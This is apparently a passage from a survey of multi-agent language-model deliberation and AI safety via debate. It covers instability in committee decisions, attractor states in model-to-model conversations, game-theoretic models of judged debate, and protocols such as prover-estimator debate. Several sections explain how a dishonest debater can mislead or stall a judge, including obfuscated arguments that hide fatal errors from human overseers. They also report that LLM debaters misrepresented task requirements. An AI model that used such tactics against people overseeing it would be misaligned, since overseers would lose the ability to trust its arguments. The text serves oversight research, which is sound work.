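One set of experiments reran commercial models on the same prompts at a temperature of 0, which makes their output nearly but not perfectly repeatable. For one health scenario, the researchers compared committees of five copies of GPT-4.1 mini with committees of five different models. In some committees, each agent had a role, such as chair or welfare advocate. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rates.

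| Committee | $r$ | Rounds for the distance to double | Growth, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 31 | 1.5 times |
| One model, roles | 0.054 | 13 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 7 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.052 | 13 | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles and mixing models each raised the rate, but doing both raised it less than mixing models alone. Removing the chair, whose job was to synthesise the discussion, lowered the rate more than removing any other role did. The estimated effect was a decrease in all five scenarios tested, though its size varied. Shortening the agents' memory from the last 15 arguments to the last three lowered the rate in all four scenarios tested, and shortening it to one argument lowered the rate in the two scenarios where this was tested. This suggests that differences grow partly because agents keep reusing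 earlier arguments.

These rates are weak evidence of exponential growth. If the runs drifted apart by independent random steps, without amplification, their typical distance would grow as $\sqrt{t}$. Fitting a line to $\ln\sqrt{t}$ over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of about 0.05. Only the mixed committee without roles has a rate well above that.

In the other set of experiments, Shimao and colleagues removed the randomness by running Qwen2.5-7B on a single graphics processor with settings that made repeated runs identical. They then tested 20 versions of each scenario with the same facts and options: the original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes. The committees' preferences diverged across versions in nearly all 12 scenarios, with and without roles, and the final recommendation often changed. Rewording also changed decisions when the agents judged the question once without discussion,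 but often less, especially in scenarios where discussions were most sensitive to rewording, so discussion tends to enlarge the effect.

Shimao and colleagues describe $r$ as an index of instability and don't claim to have proved chaos. A small change can flip a group's decision even without chaos. In a conforming group with $\kappa = 1.5$, two discussions that start with leanings of 0.01 and −0.01 initially separate at a rate of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ per round, much faster than in any committee in the table. Yet both settle, one at 0.86 and the other at −0.86.

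### From one word to a different decision

A language model writes one token at a time, so small internal differences between two runs can leave the output unchanged until they change a token. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that, in single models that reason step by step, the distance between two runs' internal states shrank while they chose the same tokens and jumped once a token differed. These jumps make it hard to assign such a system one reliable divergence rate.

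Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, traced the effect of small changes through a committee of language models. They nudged a model's internal state while it was choosing a single token, then checked whether the next ten tokens differed from the original run. When the two best candidates for the token were nearly tied, the text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials. When the best candidate had a clear lead, it changed in none of 2,560. Nudges aimed at narrowing the lead changed the text 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for nudges that widened it.

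They then let the committee continue from 15 of the altered texts. The wording remained different in all 15, preferences or the decision changed in four, and the final decision changed in three. Because the researchers selected these cases, the results show that one token can change a decision, but not how often this happens. Some of the nudges were also far larger than any disturbance a computer would produce by itself, and the researchers did not compare the committee with a single model working alone.

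### Attractors in long conversations

Sensitivity to small changes seems to conflict with the finding that long conversations between models tend to end in much the same way. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system approaches from many starting points. Stable fixed points are attractors, and so are cycles that draw in nearby states.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports on 200 conversations per model in which copies of the company's AI models talked to each other for 30 turns without a task. The "spiritual bliss" ending, a stream of cosmic affirmations and symbols, occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by trading single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. These endings occurred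 partly because the models had to keep talking. According to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, models that were free to stop did so after about seven turns, usually before the blissful stage.

A concrete topic does not always prevent such endings. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an experiment posted on the Alignment Forum, two copies of GPT-5.2 began by discussing climbing and ended by repeating a slogan about how gyms grade their routes. In three further runs, the prompt also banned the model's usual habits, such as designing frameworks and protocols. Those conversations stayed on climbing but became very technical.

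Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested dependence on the topic more systematically, with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial questions. They turned each message into a vector that encodes its meaning and subtracted the average vector for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final messages fell in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual region, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%.

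The patterns that recur across topics seem to be mostly stylistic. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners started doing the same. Opinions followed no single pattern. Some models drifted towards neutrality, whether they started out supportive or opposed, while Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance even as its messages came to resemble its partner's.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations, of 200 to 1,000 rounds, mostly among three copies of a model with no set topic. The agents kept using new words, but the range of meanings narrowed. In the 1,000-round runs, the last 500 rounds had an average cosine distance of only 0.19 from the first ten, where 0 means the text embeddings point in the same direction. Reddit discussions between people, matched with model conversations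 for topic and length, covered a wider range of meanings.

None of 13 kinds of intervention, including mixing models, adding agents, changing the prompts and inserting random material every 30 rounds, reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied one model's vocabulary by 36 but reduced its range of meanings. The early movement away from the starting point also slowed when a single model kept reading its own output, so this slowing may not require discussion. Different models ended up in different places.

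Both findings can hold because they concern different quantities. A committee may discuss health insurance for 20 rounds in the same style and vocabulary while its preference moves from one option to another. Semantic collapse therefore doesn't imply that the decision is stable. It also doesn't imply that the group has settled on a falsehood, since the agents in these conversations had no question to answer and talked for far longer than the two or three rounds of a typical debate.

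### What a settled answer is worth as evidence

The policy scenarios have no correct answer either, so the experiments of Shimao and colleagues cannot show that instability makes committees less accurate. But the same instability on a factual question would limit accuracy. Suppose that 20 wordings of one question lead a group to answer A 12 times and B eight times. The correct answer is the same for every wording, so the group is right on at most 60% of them, even if every discussion ends unanimously. A single discussion cannot reveal this instability, but rewording the question can. An answer that changes with the wording is poor evidence, but even a stable answer may be wrong, because an anchor may pull every version of the discussion to the same mistake.

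Many debate systems stop as soon as all agents agree. This rule checks only for consensus, so in the treasure chest problem it would accept 560 as readily as 595. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that the rule usually stopped discussions by the second round. By the final round, it had accepted an answer on 88–98% of questions, including those where the agents agreed on a wrong one. Waiting longer would not help much, because agents who have agreed seldom reconsider. In the twelve-round discussions of Batra and colleagues, few agents were still changing their answers at the end.

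A related test on single models shows that early agreement can mislead. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) asked a model for interim answers while it was still reasoning and stopped it once three in a row agreed with high confidence. These answers were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the model finished reasoning about the same problems. In the 186 cases where every interim answer was the same, 97.8% were correct. A controller can't use this pattern to stop early, though, because whether every answer agrees is known only once the reasoning is over.

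*From Debate to Decision* proposes a different rule, which keeps a set of plausible answers and accepts one only when no others remain. The method, conformal prediction, sizes the set so that it contains the correct answer with a specified frequency, here 95%. This requires similar questions whose answers are already known.

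## Debate before a judge as a game

A judged debate ends in a verdict whether or not the debaters agree, so the main question is which answer wins when both argue as well as they can. Game theorists have reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether the judge can check the debaters' claims.

### The debate game

In the model of Kovařík and Carey, a debate has five steps.

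1. Chance picks the state of the world. Both debaters see it, but the judge doesn't.
2. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously.
3. They take turns making arguments until the debate ends.
4. The judge carries out one experiment, which reveals something about the world.
5. A fixed rule turns the arguments and the result of the experiment into payoffs that add up to zero. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff wins.

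The designer of the debate controls the permitted answers, the kinds of argument, the length and the payoff rule. Kovařík and Carey define a strict test of a design, which requires optimal play to lead to the true answer in every state of the world. They also define weaker tests that allow a small error or average the error over all states.

Once the answers are fixed, each debater sees every move in the argument, as in chess. The debaters can therefore work out in advance how each pair of answers would fare and choose their answers accordingly.

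### Revealing facts one at a time

Kovařík and Carey study a simple version called feature debate. The world is an endless list of features, and the correct answer is a number between 0 and 1 that can be calculated from some of them. In each of $T$ rounds, each debater reveals the true value of one feature. The judge starts with correct probabilities for all the features, updates them by Bayes' rule and ends with an estimate $p$ of the correct answer. If the debaters answered $y_1$ and $y_2$, the first one's payoff is

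$$|p - y_2| - |p - y_1|,$$

so the answer closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

Suppose a machine works only if three parts all work, and each part has a 50% chance of working. All three work, so the correct answer is 1. The judge's estimate starts at 1/8. The debater who answers 1 reveals one working part per round, and the debater who answers 0 reveals irrelevant features, such as the machine's colour.

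| Rounds | Judge's final estimate | Payoff of answering 1 against 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 |

The false answer wins a one-round debate. If the debaters may give any number between 0 and 1, both do best to answer 0.25, which is wrong by 0.75. The true answer wins when there are three rounds.

If the answer depends on $k$ features, $k$ rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one round fewer, the error can be as large as 1. This happens, for example, if each feature is a random number between 0 and 1 and the claim is true only if every relevant feature is exactly 1. The judge then gives the claim a probability of zero until the last relevant feature is known.

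The machine question is also lopsided, because a debater needs three arguments to prove that the machine works but would need only one to prove that it doesn't if a part were broken.

The judge in this model treats the revealed features as if somebody had picked them at random. A shrewder judge would reach the truth after one round. If the debater who says the machine is broken talks about its colour, this judge would infer that all three parts work, because that debater would have shown any broken part.

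### Confusing and stalling the judge

Some questions cannot be answered until every relevant fact is known, such as whether the number of working parts is odd. As long as one part is unknown, the judge's estimate is 0.5, and either debater can keep it there by revealing only irrelevant features. Unless one debater has enough rounds to reveal every part alone, the best answer is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in every state of the world.

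The judge can also be confident and keep changing sides. Suppose each of ten parts has a 1% chance of being faulty, all ten are in fact faulty, and the question is whether the number of faults is odd. The judge initially puts the probability that it is odd at 9%. One revealed fault raises this to 92%, a second lowers it to 7%, and a third raises it to 93%, so the debater who speaks last wins.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this problem by reversing the order of speaking. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But the test would not detect a lopsided question. In the one-round debate about the machine, for example, the judge ends at 0.25 whoever speaks first.

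A dishonest debater can also stall. Suppose the machine could have any of several unlikely defects, each of which is harmless if an equally unlikely safeguard is present. In fact it has the defects and the safeguards. Each time the dishonest debater reveals a defect, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater must use an argument to reveal the safeguard. With five such pairs, the honest debater may need eight rounds instead of three.

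Debate works better when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the truth. Each piece then raises or lowers the log odds of the claim by a fixed amount, and each debater does best to present its strongest remaining piece. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, four pieces of evidence each add 1 to the log odds, and one subtracts 2. All the evidence together supports a probability of 88%. After one round the judge's estimate is 27%, because the single strong piece outweighs one weak one. The next three rounds bring the estimate to 50%, 73% and 88%. Since debaters present their strongest evidence first, none of a debater's later pieces can be stronger than its latest one. The judge can stop once the losing side can no longer catch up.

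### Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

Economists have studied the same question for courts, lobbying and advertising. In a model with one interested party, a seller knows a product's quality and can prove true statements about it but not false ones. If customers buy more when they expect better quality, the seller with the best product will prove its quality. The seller with the next best product will then do the same so that customers don't assume it is worse, and so on down, until customers correctly take silence as a sign of the worst quality.

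*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that this chain can break if the customer only chooses whether to buy. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the customer buys if the expected quality is at least 0.6. Any seller whose quality is at least 0.2 can choose to prove only that. The customer then expects a quality of 0.6 and buys, which is a mistake whenever the quality is between 0.2 and 0.6.

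This arrangement is no longer an equilibrium if a rival also knows the quality and wants the sale to fail. When the quality is 0.4, the rival can prove it and stop the sale. The same reasoning applies to any debate with two possible verdicts in which both debaters know the truth and can prove it. If the judge sometimes gave the wrong verdict in some state of the world, the debater who loses as a result could gain by proving the truth, which would make the judge decide in its favour. The judge must therefore be right in every equilibrium.

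*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) credits a more general version to Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. In that version, if in every state some party wants that state to be known, the only equilibrium reveals everything. Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated judge who knows the parties' interests may not need competition between them. A less sophisticated judge does need it, and it is generally enough only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the judge is trying to serve those interests.

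Debaters often don't know in advance what the evidence will show. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, let opponents commission independent studies, whose results the judge sees. It is always an equilibrium for all of them to commission studies that settle the question, because once one has done so, the others can't change the outcome. Usually no equilibrium leaves the judge in doubt. Each side can force full disclosure, and the payoffs add up to zero, so in any equilibrium each side gets exactly what full disclosure would give it. If doubt remained, at least one side could typically do better than that by commissioning a more decisive study. The conclusion can fail if the available studies are too limited.

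Debaters also need to be able to expose flaws in each other's answers. In an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies can each test only their own drug. Each sells to 25% of customers if neither publishes a test and to 34% if both do. But a company that publishes alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither publishes. If each could test the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can bury useful information under useless messages, which rules out stalling. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosure is costly, adding informed parties can leave the judge worse off.

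### The best rules for a short debate

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask how a judge should decide when there is no time to hear everything. Each of five facts favours debater 1 or debater 2, and the debater favoured by at least three should win. The judge can hear only two facts. Debaters cannot lie, and each can present only facts in its own favour. The best rule gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible states.

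If only debater 1 speaks and wins by presenting any two favourable facts, there are ten mistakes. Requiring both facts to come from the group 1, 2, 3 or both from the group 4, 5 cuts the mistakes to four. If both debaters present one fact simultaneously, the minimum is five. The fewest mistakes, three, occur when debater 2 replies to debater 1 under the following rule.

| Debater 1 presents | Debater 2 wins only by replying with |
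|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

The rule lets the judge learn about facts that nobody presents. If debater 1 presents fact 1 and debater 2 can't answer with fact 2, the judge learns that fact 2 also favours debater 1. The rule still looks arbitrary, since all five facts carry equal weight, and facts 1 and 3 don't defeat each other. It fails only when debater 1 has exactly facts 1 and 2, exactly facts 3 and 4, or exactly facts 1, 3 and 5.

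People seem to read replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a dispute about which of two television channels was better. An opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with an equally favourable report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. Wednesday's was the better reply according to 69% of them. Choosing Thursday's might suggest that Wednesday's report was unfavourable.

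### When talk is free

In the models so far, debaters could hide facts but not invent them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, instead study cheap talk, in which an informed party can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check any of it.

Suppose an expert knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to guess it exactly, but the expert wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. If the listener believed precise reports, the expert would exaggerate. In the most informative equilibrium, the expert reveals only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the listener guesses 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who sees exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the expert wanted the guess to be at least 0.25 too high, no message would convey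 any information. In general, the expert can convey more information when the two parties' interests are closer.

Valsecchi (2008) explains in *Learning from Experts* that there is also always a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. If the listener ignores the messages, the expert has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the listener is right to ignore them.

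A second expert can help. According to Valsecchi's survey, two perfectly informed experts can reveal everything they know when the decision has several dimensions, even if their interests conflict sharply with the listener's. But these experts' preferences depend partly on the facts, while a debater rewarded only for winning wants the same verdict regardless of the facts.

### Does zero-sum debate tell the judge anything?

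Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply cheap talk to judged debate. Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and each wants only to win. The judge starts with their first answers and the reasoning behind them. Let $R_0$ be the lowest error rate that a judge could achieve with this starting information. The judge then chooses a rule $J$ for deciding debates, and the debaters settle into whichever equilibrium $e$ is worst for the judge. The result is that

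$$\min_J \max_e P(\text{wrong verdict}) = R_0.$$

The error rate is exactly $R_0$. The judge can achieve $R_0$ by ignoring the debate. Whatever rule the judge uses, the debaters' payoffs depend only on what they say, not on what is true, so each debater has an optimal strategy, possibly randomized, that ignores the truth. If both debaters use such strategies, the judge learns nothing about the truth from the transcript and cannot do better than $R_0$.

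Chen and colleagues present this as a worst case and accept that informative equilibria exist. But if both debaters know the answer, no equilibrium gives a verdict more accurate than the judge's starting information allows. The debaters have the same messages and payoffs whether the claim is true or false, so they play the same zero-sum game either way. All equilibria of that game have the same value, so the debater arguing for the claim is equally likely to win whether or not it is true.

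Debaters who each know only part of the answer can do better. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private, and Alice argues that the coins match while Bob argues that they don't. The judge rules for Alice if they report the same side. If one debater is truthful, the other can't gain by lying, because the truthful report is equally likely to be heads or tails. Truthful reports are therefore an equilibrium, in which the verdict is always right. But random reports are also an equilibrium, and then the verdict is right only half the time.

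This result and Ravindran and Cui's both concern zero-sum games, but the judge learns nothing new in this one and usually learns everything in theirs. Opposed interests therefore do not by themselves make debate uninformative. The decisive difference is that Ravindran and Cui's judge sees genuine evidence.

### A cooperative alternative

Chen and colleagues propose rewarding each debater for the information its messages add about the truth. The judge's error rate is then at most $R_0$. It is strictly lower only if the messages can change the judge's verdict, so Chen and colleagues are not quite right that any information lowers it. If a judge is 90% sure and the messages move this to 85% or 95%, the verdict and the error rate stay the same.

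The comparison also favours cooperation, because Chen and colleagues evaluate cooperative debate at its best equilibrium and competitive debate at its worst. And their model assumes that the debaters want to inform the judge. But judged debate was proposed for supervising systems whose motives people cannot assume are good, and nobody can reward debaters for true information without knowing what is true.

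In the experiments, language models had to decide whether GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task contained a mistake. The first debater's model also served as the judge. The table shows the F2 score, which combines the share of mistakes found with the share of flagged responses that did contain a mistake, and gives more weight to the first.

| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better model alone | Competitive | Cooperative |
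|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 84.7 |

Cooperative debate did much better than competitive debate, but it beat the better model alone by at most 4.1 points and did worse than that model in two cases. Discussions in which the models sought agreement scored only 0.7 to 4.2 points lower than cooperative debate.

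The theorem does not explain why competitive debate did so badly, because a judge who can learn nothing from a debate should ignore it and do no worse than before. These judges believed misleading arguments. Competitive debaters often misrepresented the requirements of the task or made overconfident claims, and a separate rater found that their transcripts had the largest share of claims contradicted by the evidence.

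The experiments do not isolate the effect of incentives either. Chen and colleagues told the models how to behave instead of training them on the two kinds of reward. The cooperative version also skipped the debate when the models already agreed, asked debaters to look for flaws in their own claims, and used a program to check that their quotations matched the source text. Skipping the same debates improved the competitive version but did not close the gap. The quotation check matters for the theory because it made part of what the cooperative debaters said verifiable.

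### What the judge has to check

The cheap-talk argument requires that a false statement work as well as a true one, but a single check can be enough to put a liar at a disadvantage. In feature debate, the judge can verify only one feature per debate, but Kovařík and Carey rule out lies because an opponent could point out any misreported feature, and the judge could then test it and penalise the liar.

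Glazer and Rubinstein give an example in which one proven fact settles the debate. Debater 1 names three of the five facts and says that they favour its side. Debater 2 wins only by proving that one of them doesn't favour debater 1. If debater 1 deserves to win, it can name three facts that favour it, and debater 2 can't refute any of them. Otherwise, any three facts it names include at least one that favours debater 2, and debater 2 can prove it. The verdict is therefore right in all 32 states. Without such a claim, debates with two proven facts gave the wrong verdict in at least three states, so an unproven claim can be very useful if the opponent can refute it.

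Debate could let a judge settle questions that are too large to check in full. In an example by Kovařík and Carey, a judge who can inspect only one pixel has to decide whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. They make increasingly specific claims until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which the judge inspects. This works only if the debaters can find the decisive detail, which may take more computation than they have.

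The judge's check need not be perfect to favor true claims. Suppose that when an opponent objects, the judge finds the flaw in a false claim 70% of the time and wrongly accepts the objection to a true claim 20% of the time. A true claim then survives an objection with probability 80% and a false one with probability 30%, so a debater does better by telling the truth. If the judge accepted objections to true and false claims equally often, the debater would again have no incentive to be truthful. Checking quotations can fail in this way, because a genuine passage may not support the conclusion a debater draws from it.

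*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two opposed parties who can lie, but bigger lies reduce the liar's payoff more. This puts the model between games where claims must be proven and games where lying has no penalty. Babbling is no longer an equilibrium, but misreporting occurs in every equilibrium, and the equilibria that always lead to the right decision depend on implausible beliefs. In the more plausible equilibria, the judge learns the truth only some of the time, most reliably when one option is much better than the other. An impartial investigation can then be better than a contest between two sides.

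### Which equilibria remain

If either debater can prove the truth within the time allowed, and the judge recognises a proof, there is no equilibrium in which a false answer wins. If both debaters defended the same false answer, each would gain by switching to the true one.

In shorter debates, the outcome depends on the judge's rule and on whether the judge commits to it in advance. Without commitment, Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule can arise in equilibrium, but so can worse ones. In one of the worse equilibria, debater 1 presents the lowest-numbered fact in its favour, and debater 2 replies with the next fact in its own favour, if there is one. The judge infers that the facts each debater skipped favour the other side. Glazer and Rubinstein describe this equilibrium as particularly natural, but it leads to seven mistakes, compared with three under their best rule. A judge who commits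 to the best rule in advance avoids this equilibrium.

When messages don't directly affect payoffs, a babbling equilibrium always exists. This is true even when the debaters want to help the judge, because a judge who expects noise will ignore them.

Even when truth can win, debaters may have to work out how. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for each debater. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, offers only a Stackelberg guarantee, meaning that for every dishonest strategy Alice commits to, Bob has a winning reply. That reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways, and if Bob doesn't find it, a false answer can survive.

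## Debaters with limited computing power

A debater can use a winning reply only if it can find one, and refuting a false claim can take far more computation than making it. To study this gap, theorists measure how the number of steps needed to answer a question grows with the question's length. If that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, the question can be answered in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for what is feasible.

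### What unlimited debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues asked which questions a polynomial-time judge could settle with the help of debaters who have unlimited computing power. Alone, the judge can answer only the questions in the class P. If one agent proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can also answer the questions in NP. With two debaters who make polynomially many statements, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time.

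The proof rests on a standard theorem that any question $x$ in PSPACE has an equivalent of the form

$$\exists s_0\;\forall s_1\;\exists s_2\;\cdots\; H(x, s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots),$$

where $H$ is a polynomial-time check. In words, there is a statement $s_0$ such that for every reply $s_1$ there is a further statement $s_2$, and so on, that makes the check succeed. Alice chooses the statements marked $\exists$, Bob chooses those marked $\forall$, and the judge runs $H$. If the answer to the question is yes, Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob says. If it is no, Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice says.

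Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many lie in each half of the range. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | True count for each half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
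| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is not prime. There are about $10^{30}$ numbers with up to 100 binary digits, but a debate about how many of them are prime needs only 100 splits.

But Bob must know at every split which half contains the lie. If he picks a half that Alice counted correctly, she can defend it honestly and win. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around $2^{50}$, or $10^{15}$, steps. They present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained debaters to solve every problem in PSPACE.

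### How little the judge has to read

With unlimited debaters, the judge can also ignore nearly all of the transcript. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. Suppose that a circuit of $s$ logic gates, each with two inputs, computes the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, its value and the values of its two inputs, which takes at most

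$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a million gates, that is 23 bits.

Alice can also write out the judge's own calculation, and Bob can point to an error in it. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, the judge therefore needs to read only on the order of $\log n$ bits for a question of $n$ bits. The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, could only ever read from fewer than $2^\ell$ positions. If every bit of the question can affect the answer, $\ell$ must therefore be at least $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

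Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits to decide a million-bit question, however hard it is, but 20 is the minimum. The upper limit depends on the judge's calculation, and is 43 bits if that calculation takes $n^2$ gates and 63 if it takes $n^3$. These numbers are still very small, but they measure only how much the judge reads, not how hard it is to judge.

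### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated physics problems before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest Alice claims that it has none, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these sub-claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that.

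Guessing doesn't help Bob much. Suppose Alice splits her claim into ten sub-claims, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten final steps. If only one of the 1,000 steps is wrong, Bob will find it by guessing in one debate out of 1,000, on average.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics arguments worried them more. To construct one, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim must sound natural and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts it and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, ten such sub-claims will include about five falsehoods that the debater can build on, none of which looks suspicious.

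The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. If the judge checks a few steps, the honest argument's steps always hold up, and the obfuscated argument's steps almost always do. An expert might sense that an argument is contrived, but that sense may come from having solved many similar problems, and a judge without that experience can't check it. The evidence for this is a handful of worked examples, though Barnes and Christiano found they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying.

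If they are right, debaters with limited computing power can establish far less than the PSPACE theorem suggests. The judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to check in full, or if any wrong version of it would contain so many errors that a random check would probably find one. Later protocols develop these two possibilities.

### Writing the argument out in full

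Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prevent Alice from hiding errors by making her write out every step. Suppose her answer takes $T$ steps to justify, and some of them require human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Bob reads all the steps and names one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that one.

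The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and does work that grows only slightly faster than $T$. Bob has to predict what a human would say about each step, but a person judges only the disputed one, so the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

A dishonest debater can also exploit the variation in human judgements. Irving and colleagues pointed out that if an argument involves chance, Alice could choose outcomes that each look plausible but are extremely unlikely to all occur together. In the later protocol, Alice instead states the probability of each outcome, and both debaters contribute to the random number that decides it. For example, in a review of research on caffeine and learning, she might say that a human would find a certain study flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the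 study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them judge it flawed.

The required number of ratings depends on how strongly the final answer reacts to small changes in people's judgements. If shifting every judgement's probability by 1 percentage point can shift the final answer's probability by up to $K$ points, the number of ratings grows as $K^2$. It does not grow with the length of the argument, but the published protocol still requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step when $K = 1$, and would need much smaller constants to be practical.

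The larger burden falls on the debaters. A software developer, for instance, would have to explain every piece of a program in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in a form an AI system can follow but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. A 1,000-step argument that grew to the cube of its length would have a billion steps.

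### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced a protocol that returns to splitting claims but doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice must show where he is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the current version, which corrects an error in the main theorem. The debate goes through $d$ levels, numbered downwards from $d$.

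1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states his probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws a yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward, $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability, $\hat p$, is too low ($v = 1$), too high ($v = -1$) or about right ($v = 0$). She then splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims. An agreed rule determines from their truth whether the claim is true.
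3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The computer draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. Let $z$ be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. At level $k$, Alice receives $\rho^{-k}\,v\,(z - \hat p)$, and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim. Bob's probability for it becomes the new $\hat p$, and they return to step 2, one level down.
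6. At level 0, Alice again says which way Bob is wrong. The human judge then decides whether the remaining sub-claim is true, and this verdict serves as $z$.

An obfuscated argument might have ten sub-claims, one of them false, with neither debater able to tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't exploit this. If she picks a sub-claim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

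### Why the argument must be robust

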